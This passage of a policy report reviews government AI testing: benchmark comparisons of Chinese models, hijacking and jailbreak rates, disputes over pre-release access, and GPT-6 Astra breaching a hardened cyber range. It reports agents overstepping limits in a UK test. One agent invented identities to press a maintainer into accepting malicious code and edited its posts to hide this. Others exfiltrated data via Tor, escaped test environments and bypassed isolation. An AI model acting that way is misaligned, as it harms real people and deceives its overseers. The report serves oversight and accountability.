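- Ability: the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.
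- Cost: one American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average.
- Hijacking: in this attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
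- Jailbreaks: with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Propaganda: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The centre called the results preliminary and wrote that its measures had known "methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk. It also said it was not claiming that any model was better than another in general. But in the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

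The scores only partly support Lutnick. In a December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed scores on eight benchmarks for most of the same models. DeepSeek's V3.1 was well behind the best closed models. For example, it solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But V3.1 was roughly level with gpt-oss, the one American model that was also open-weight, beating it on six of the eight benchmarks and losing only on the two that measured hacking.

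*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the report a political hit piece. Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument too. He wrongly complained that the centre had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, as gpt-oss was in the set. His complaint that it had not tested older American models is stronger. In the institutes' own 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with nearly all harmful requests under a reused attack. The attacks and questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that DeepSeek's 94% reflected safeguards about a year behind the American ones, which had also been poor a year earlier.

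### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of benchmarks

In spring 2026 DeepSeek's technical report put its new model, V4 Pro, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) disagreed. On 1 May it reported that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. It had run nine benchmarks in five fields, and these six give the flavour:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
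|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro does about as well as Opus 4.6 in the first three rows and much worse in the last three, which DeepSeek left out of its own report. The centre wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, so the tasks can't have been in V4 Pro's training data.

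To turn such scores into a lag in months, the centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. The centre fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The lag is roughly the age of the American model with the same ability.

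A government could skew results against a model through its choice of benchmarks, just as a company can skew them in its own model's favour. The centre says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out choosing them to fit those results. But the outcome still depends on which fields it chose and how it weighted them. It weighted every field equally, so abstract reasoning, with one listed benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, which had three benchmarks on which every model scored at least 90%. The centre also estimated part of V4 Pro's capture-the-flag score, because it had run only some of the tasks.

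Other measurements of the gap vary a good deal:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it did worse than an American model seven months older.
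- A personal web page by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated a lag of 2.2 months from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Eight months is therefore towards the high end, but it isn't an outlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized the centre's chart for showing a widening gap when the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one, and added that the centre probably had a political agenda. In its written findings, the centre puts the lag at roughly eight months and doesn't claim that it is growing.

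### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and taking control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact ExploitBench scores.

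| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Three months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, and Anthropic had kept that model from the public.

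Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. The institutes published no refusal rate or jailbreak results, so it is unclear how the model responds to someone who openly asks for help with a crime. Its behavior in the tests may not show this, since another model, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

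The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They did not name the American models. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench here but 21.4% in the US centre's report two weeks earlier, so the smaller gaps in the table call for caution, though a difference of that size is far too small to explain the 44-point gap.

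Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported. The UK AI Security Institute had said it would then test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models, but it had listed no such results on its site by late October. In August a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

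### What an institute gains and loses without an agreement

The clearest benefit of testing without the developer's agreement is that the institute can publish its disagreements with the company in its own words. In its GLM-5.2 report, the US centre compared Z.ai's published claims with its own results. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The centre also noted that Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. By contrast, the public learned the centre's opinion of Claude Fable 5's safeguards only from one phrase written by Anthropic.

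An institute that runs the weights itself can also keep its test questions private. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so Z.ai never saw the tests. It could not do this with Kimi K3, whose weights had not yet been released. The institutes did not say who hosted the model. If it was Moonshot, the company could have seen the test questions, which the UK institute normally asks developers not to log.

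Set-up is harder without the developer's help. The centre had to work out which version of GLM-5.2 Z.ai's customers get, and it reran some of the company's benchmarks to check for mistakes. The model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had publicly recommended. Developers may have other tricks that they would share only with a partner. The UK institute said its results probably understated open models slightly, because it had not tuned its methods to them.

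Without the developer's agreement, testers don't get a helpful-only version of a model, one without trained refusals. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, but the US centre chose not to, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. This probably made little difference to hacking tests, because V4 Pro refused only a few of the UK tasks and the testers got round those refusals by asking again. The testers also had no access to the developers' training data or internal monitoring, whereas in 2025 they had access to some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal material.

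Most importantly, the test usually comes too late to change the product. OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day of the US centre's report. Z.ai can improve its next model, but it can't recall copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because the institutes published their finding about its safeguards four days before the weights were due, but Moonshot released the weights anyway. Such results are useful mainly to defenders. The UK institute estimates that defenders have four to seven months before open models match the hacking ability of today's closed ones.

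These tests also depend partly on agreements with other developers. The centre ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, presumably with the companies' help. Without that help, it could still have scored Kimi K3, but it would have struggled to measure how far the model was behind the frontier.

### Whether a rival's government is a fair tester

The US government has an interest in these results. NIST says the centre's duties include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Senator Budd's office praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models as part of the effort to keep America ahead. Around the time of the Kimi K3 test, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude Fable 5's answers. It isn't clear which way this interest would push a dishonest tester, because officials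 who want Americans to avoid Chinese models would prefer low scores, while those who want tighter export controls might prefer alarming ones.

Some of the centre's published results are unfavourable to American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. It reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. A separate evaluation, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, also put GLM-5.2 a few months behind on ability and far behind on safety.

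Because the weights are open, sceptics in any country can check the results by downloading the same model and running the public benchmarks. They can't rerun the hijacking test or PortBench, which are private.

Bias is more likely in what the centre chooses to test and publish. Hartford objected that it had looked for Chinese political bias but not for American. American models may also have absorbed Chinese state propaganda through their training data, according to research in *Nature* reported by Fortune (2026), though the research found no sign that Beijing had targeted them. Since June 2026 the centre has published weaknesses in Chinese models while its results on American ones mostly stay inside the government, so the published record could be lopsided even if each report is accurate.

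### The missing propaganda results

The Action Plan told the centre to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with party talking points. The centre appears to have last published such results in December 2025, for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The centre rated it about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested. China Media Project (2025) had similarly found, using a non-profit's data, that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to then.

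The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no propaganda results. The V4 Pro report came out a month before the June order, so the wider halt can't explain why these results stopped appearing. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary in August whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The centre may still be running the tests privately.

A government tester could help settle some of the open questions. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line from them, whereas Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* described work by the company CTGT that suggested otherwise. Repeating the centre's questions on products built from Chinese models would show how much of the censorship reaches their users.

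## Access refused or delayed: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the US request to hold models back from Britain

The UK institute gets access to closed models before release only if their developers provide it. In 2025 Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them.

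### What Google had promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes the first and eighth. Under the first, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, it explains "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. According to Fortune (2025), companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but were still meant to share these with their home governments, which in Google's case was the United States government.

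None of this entitled the UK institute to early access. A company could show the institute nothing and still keep the eighth commitment, as long as it said so.

### When the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro

TIME and PauseAI give most of the dates:

- 25 March 2025: Google released the model, labelled "experimental", without publishing any safety results. Within days it was open to all of Google's free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
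- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini said that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a report when the model left the experimental stage.
- 9 April: Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK or US institute had tested the model. It had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models.
- 16 April: Google published a model card, its name for a system card. It ran to eight pages, with a brief section on safety and nothing about outside testers.
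- 28 April: a 17-page update mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. Google reported "significant", though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas that included hacking.
- 29 August: Google told TIME that the UK institute had received the model, but only after the release of 25 March.

TIME reported no exact date for the handover, so it could have been a day or several months late. Google told TIME that the institute and other outsiders check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". That was true, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the institute had checked the model before release.

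PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of the first commitment and the letter of the eighth. The second charge is stronger. On the first, Google said it had done its own tests before the release, and the words "as appropriate" let a company decide how much outsiders contribute. On the eighth, Google took five months to say what part the institute had played, and did so only after a journalist asked. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because anyone could use the product. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments. xAI also fell short, as it had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released that July.

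### What the parliamentarians asked for and got

In July 2025 an MP had first asked ministers, in a written question, how well Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark did not assess Google's compliance. The institute is part of the department that answered, so the department could presumably have found out when the institute received the model.

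On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, published an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked the head of Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say, for every release, which government agencies and other outsiders had tested the model and when.

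Google met part of their last request, for one model, through TIME. It named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and disclosed that the UK institute had become involved after the release. The statement TIME reported contains no new definition of deployment and no timeline.

Google's practice does seem to have improved, though no evidence shows whether the letter influenced this. A parliamentary question in January 2026 was based on the premise that Google had given the UK institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has tested or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He repeated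 this in March when an MP asked about xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The American request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK institute. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards for hacking and biology, and at launch only vetted American organisations could use it. The Financial Times first reported the omission about a week later. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic gave no reason, though it had written at launch that it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

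eWeek pointed out that the UK institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction to American users, so the restriction doesn't explain the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from it. The cause may be that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests in August, after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK test. But the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests the US government was behind the decision.

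On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

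There is a reasonable case for the US request. A model that can break into company networks is sensitive, and each additional group with access adds some risk of a leak or an accident. American agencies may also need time to fix the systems the model can attack. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that the UK institute had more capacity overall than the US centre. If so, putting the British testers second could also deprive the Americans of useful findings.

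The request concerned the order of testing, so in principle the UK institute would still test the models after the Americans. Under Executive Order 14409, the American review can take up to 30 days. Because the developer sets the launch date, British testers would have only the time left between the review and the launch, which could be none.

The reports differ on how firm the request was. Stan wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them. No report cites a law that would have compelled the companies. But in June the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market with a few hours' warning, so neither company could safely refuse a White House request.

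### Which models were affected

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had held back within a month. Neither company confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI complied.

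| Model | Release | With the UK institute before release? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No | Google told TIME five months later |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | Financial Times report |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not | Politico report |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear | Politico report of the request |

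The institute lost more by missing the early test of Mythos 5.1 than by missing that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer. It could use Gemini as any customer could once Google had released it, but by then it was too late for Google to change the safeguards before the public had access.

An outside tester, the nonprofit METR (2026), did have access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, to assess how well the model could do AI research. Its assessment was mostly a review of information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The assessment also covered a different subject from the UK tests. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released. The UK institute had tested the hacking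 abilities of both earlier Mythos generations, so it could have compared the new model with them directly.

### The British response and the reversal

The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and noted that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. After Politico's story, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

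In private, officials were more worried, fearing that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some outsiders thought this was already happening. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

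The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's summary attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute would see again. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request may have been broader than Politico knew.

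The reports don't set out the terms, and it remains unclear whether American agencies still go first. The October reversal came nearly six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, too late to give British testers time with the model before its release. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The minister did not say whether that meant all of them, and the statement does not acknowledge what happened in September.

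### How missing tests mislead

In both cases the British government had no legal power to insist on access. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026), a Commons committee report, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's rules. In 2025, when the institute saw Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on Google's launch plans, and the company had said it wanted its most intelligent model in more people's hands "asap". In 2026 access apparently depended on the US government's preference. British ministers announced neither gap in access, and the public learned of both through journalists.

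The government's refusal to comment makes such gaps hard to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institute gets 80 of 100 new models before release and publishes results for half of those. The public sees 40 reports and nothing on the other 60 models, of which the institute tested 40 and never had early access to 20. Someone who finds no report on a model can't tell whether the institute tested it, so a company that refused access looks the same as one that cooperated fully. Ministers said in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models since its founding, according to Parallel Parliament, but they didn't say how many it had missed.

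The missing tests probably didn't go missing at random. Companies are in the greatest hurry with the models they expect to beat their rivals, and Washington is most protective of the models that are best at hacking. Mythos 5.1 was the strongest hacking model its maker had released, so British testers had more to learn from it than from most. The published tests may therefore over-represent models that nobody was rushing or guarding. This bias may be slight, since the institute did get Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which were also alarming. It would presumably grow whenever relations with Washington worsened.

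Tests of one model can also lend credibility to a later model that the institute has not seen. A legislator who remembered the UK results on Mythos Preview might well assume that Mythos 5.1 had been tested too. Even specialists lose track of which models the institute saw before launch. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from the UK institute before launch, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without an early test 17 months before. The newspaper may have meant an outright refusal, but Google's late handover also meant that its model launched before the institute had tested it.

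The government could fix much of this without publishing any test results. After each major release, it could state whether the institute had the model beforehand and for how many days. The commercial objection is weak by then, because the model is already on sale. A stronger objection is that a company might resent being listed as "no access" and cooperate less next time.

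## GPT-6.2 Astra and the UK institute's own testing errors

The UK institute got early access to OpenAI's strongest models in autumn 2026. On 1 December it reported that two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. It also reported that its own mistake had made the break-in easier. In the summer it had disclosed a more serious failure, in which AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations.

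### What OpenAI had claimed

"Critical" is the highest rating for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when someone has given it only a general goal.

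OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, one level below Critical. It said at first that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the coming GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The system card of 17 November gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

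### The range and the results

The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to see whether a model could find its own way through a company network that specialists had designed with likely attacks in mind. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and the work took five months.

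The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate parts, which are for the main business, systems management and research. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitored each machine for attacks. The models started on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. The testers told them only their goal, which was to recover an encoded form of the main administrator's password for the research part.

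| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence but don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. The institute also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

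The five hours that several headlines reported for GPT-6.2 Astra was the time of its fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that the institute had allowed Claude Mythos Preview on its much easier ranges in April.

The institute was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests and that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

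The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, and published its own report two weeks after the launch. Legislators could read the result in the institute's words, as with Mythos Preview, but only once the model was on sale.

### Conditions that limit the result

OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off during the tests, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the scores don't describe the public versions. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. The range tests can't show whether those measures work.

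The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them, so the test doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden in a live network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives some evidence on this. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The institute's range tested the kind of skill that had improved but didn't test evasion, which apparently hadn't.

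Other conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one. The testers had turned off several Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems. This last difference could also have made the network harder to attack, because a small, tidy network gives an attacker fewer openings.

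The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute argues that better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### The router fault and the "Critical" rating

The setup error in the range's router let a model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The institute said that the models had in effect begun from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had access to the network.

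Unlike weak elicitation, a flaw in the test target can raise a model's score and make a false, alarming claim look true.

The institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models, given only a general goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The fault weakens the "start to finish" claim, since the models could skip the first stage. It does much less to weaken the finding that they worked alone and found new methods, because they still had no login details and had to defeat the internal defences. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably skip that stage too, yet it failed every time, so the fault can't explain the difference between the models.

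The fault arguably made the test more realistic, since nobody had planted it, the models apparently had to notice it and work out how to use it, and real networks contain plenty of similar mistakes. But the hole in the router meant that the network was not quite the one the experts had reviewed, and it is harder to call it hardened. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both testers may be right about the networks they used. OpenAI's two criteria depend on the word "hardened" but don't specify which protections a target needs.

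The evidence therefore still supports the rating, but it shows only that these models can take over a well-protected internal network if they start with a foothold and nobody is watching. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold within it, which should show how much the fault mattered.

A reader could still think the institute's support covers more than it does. In its September announcement, OpenAI explained the rating as an ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. The institute instead tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on one simulated network, an ability that is also enough for the rating under OpenAI's rules. Ministers had made a similar mistake in April, when they treated a test of Mythos Preview's attacks as proof that it had found thousands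 of flaws.

The NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post matters as advice to companies, but it isn't a second test, and the NCSC had helped with the range.

### The agents that left the test

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' misuse filters off and with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in ten of those runs agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute's figures break down as follows:

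| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but this is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs were not independent, which probably also made them less useful for comparing the two ranges.

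In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

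The institute gave four main causes:

- The agents kept pursuing a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.
- Staff had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.
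- Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people and systems alone. Such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

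It could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they thought they were inside a fictional exercise.

The institute said it would allow internet access only where staff can justify it, add monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and check that each task can be solved the way its designers intended. It also began auditing its past tests for similar unnoticed behaviour and planned an independent review by METR.

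Some of this was in place for the December test, where the models on Zero Energy had no internet access, but another configuration error got through. The July error had made the task look harder than it was, while this one made it easier. Checking the intended route would not have caught the router fault, because Zero Energy had no intended route. Testers can try a planted route themselves to see whether the range behaves as planned, but if they haven't planted one and a model gets through, they have to work out afterwards how much of its success was due to their own mistake.

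### What the admissions are worth

Outside experts disagreed about the July test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, who said "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, said the experiment was good science and the disclosure was right, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

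Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reached real systems during other testers' security tests that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so its mistake was in one respect more avoidable than OpenAI's.

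The institute disclosed the incident quickly. Its report was public by 5 August, eight days after the alarm, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it. The institute called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It told GitHub, where the agents had posted their code, and contacted others affected. Two months later, the US centre and two other American agencies recommended ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), including contacting affected parties and informing the public. The list also includes monitoring for unexpected activity, where the institute had fallen short.

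An admission is stronger evidence of honesty when the mistake could have stayed hidden. The July incident would probably have come out anyway, because the agents had left traces on a public website, a maintainer had argued with one of them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had an interest in what their models had done. The institute still deserves credit for the speed and detail of its disclosure.

The router fault is better evidence. Few people outside the AI Security Institute and its partners could have discovered it, and the result would have looked more impressive without it. The institute gains from dramatic results, so admitting the fault went against its interest. It has volunteered a weakness before. Its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform, and reported finding and fixing a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other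 users.

These admissions give a legislator reason to believe that the institute reports the errors it finds, but they can't show how many it misses. In July the agents were active for three days before anyone noticed, and the institute was unsure enough of its past tests to audit them. Its account of the incident also has the same weakness as a developer's system card, because the organisation at fault held the records and wrote the report. That is why an outside review such as METR's matters. METR had already done similar work on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

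An admitted error should lower confidence in a result in proportion to how much the error could have changed that result. Readers of the December report can make that adjustment because the institute explained what the router fault allowed.

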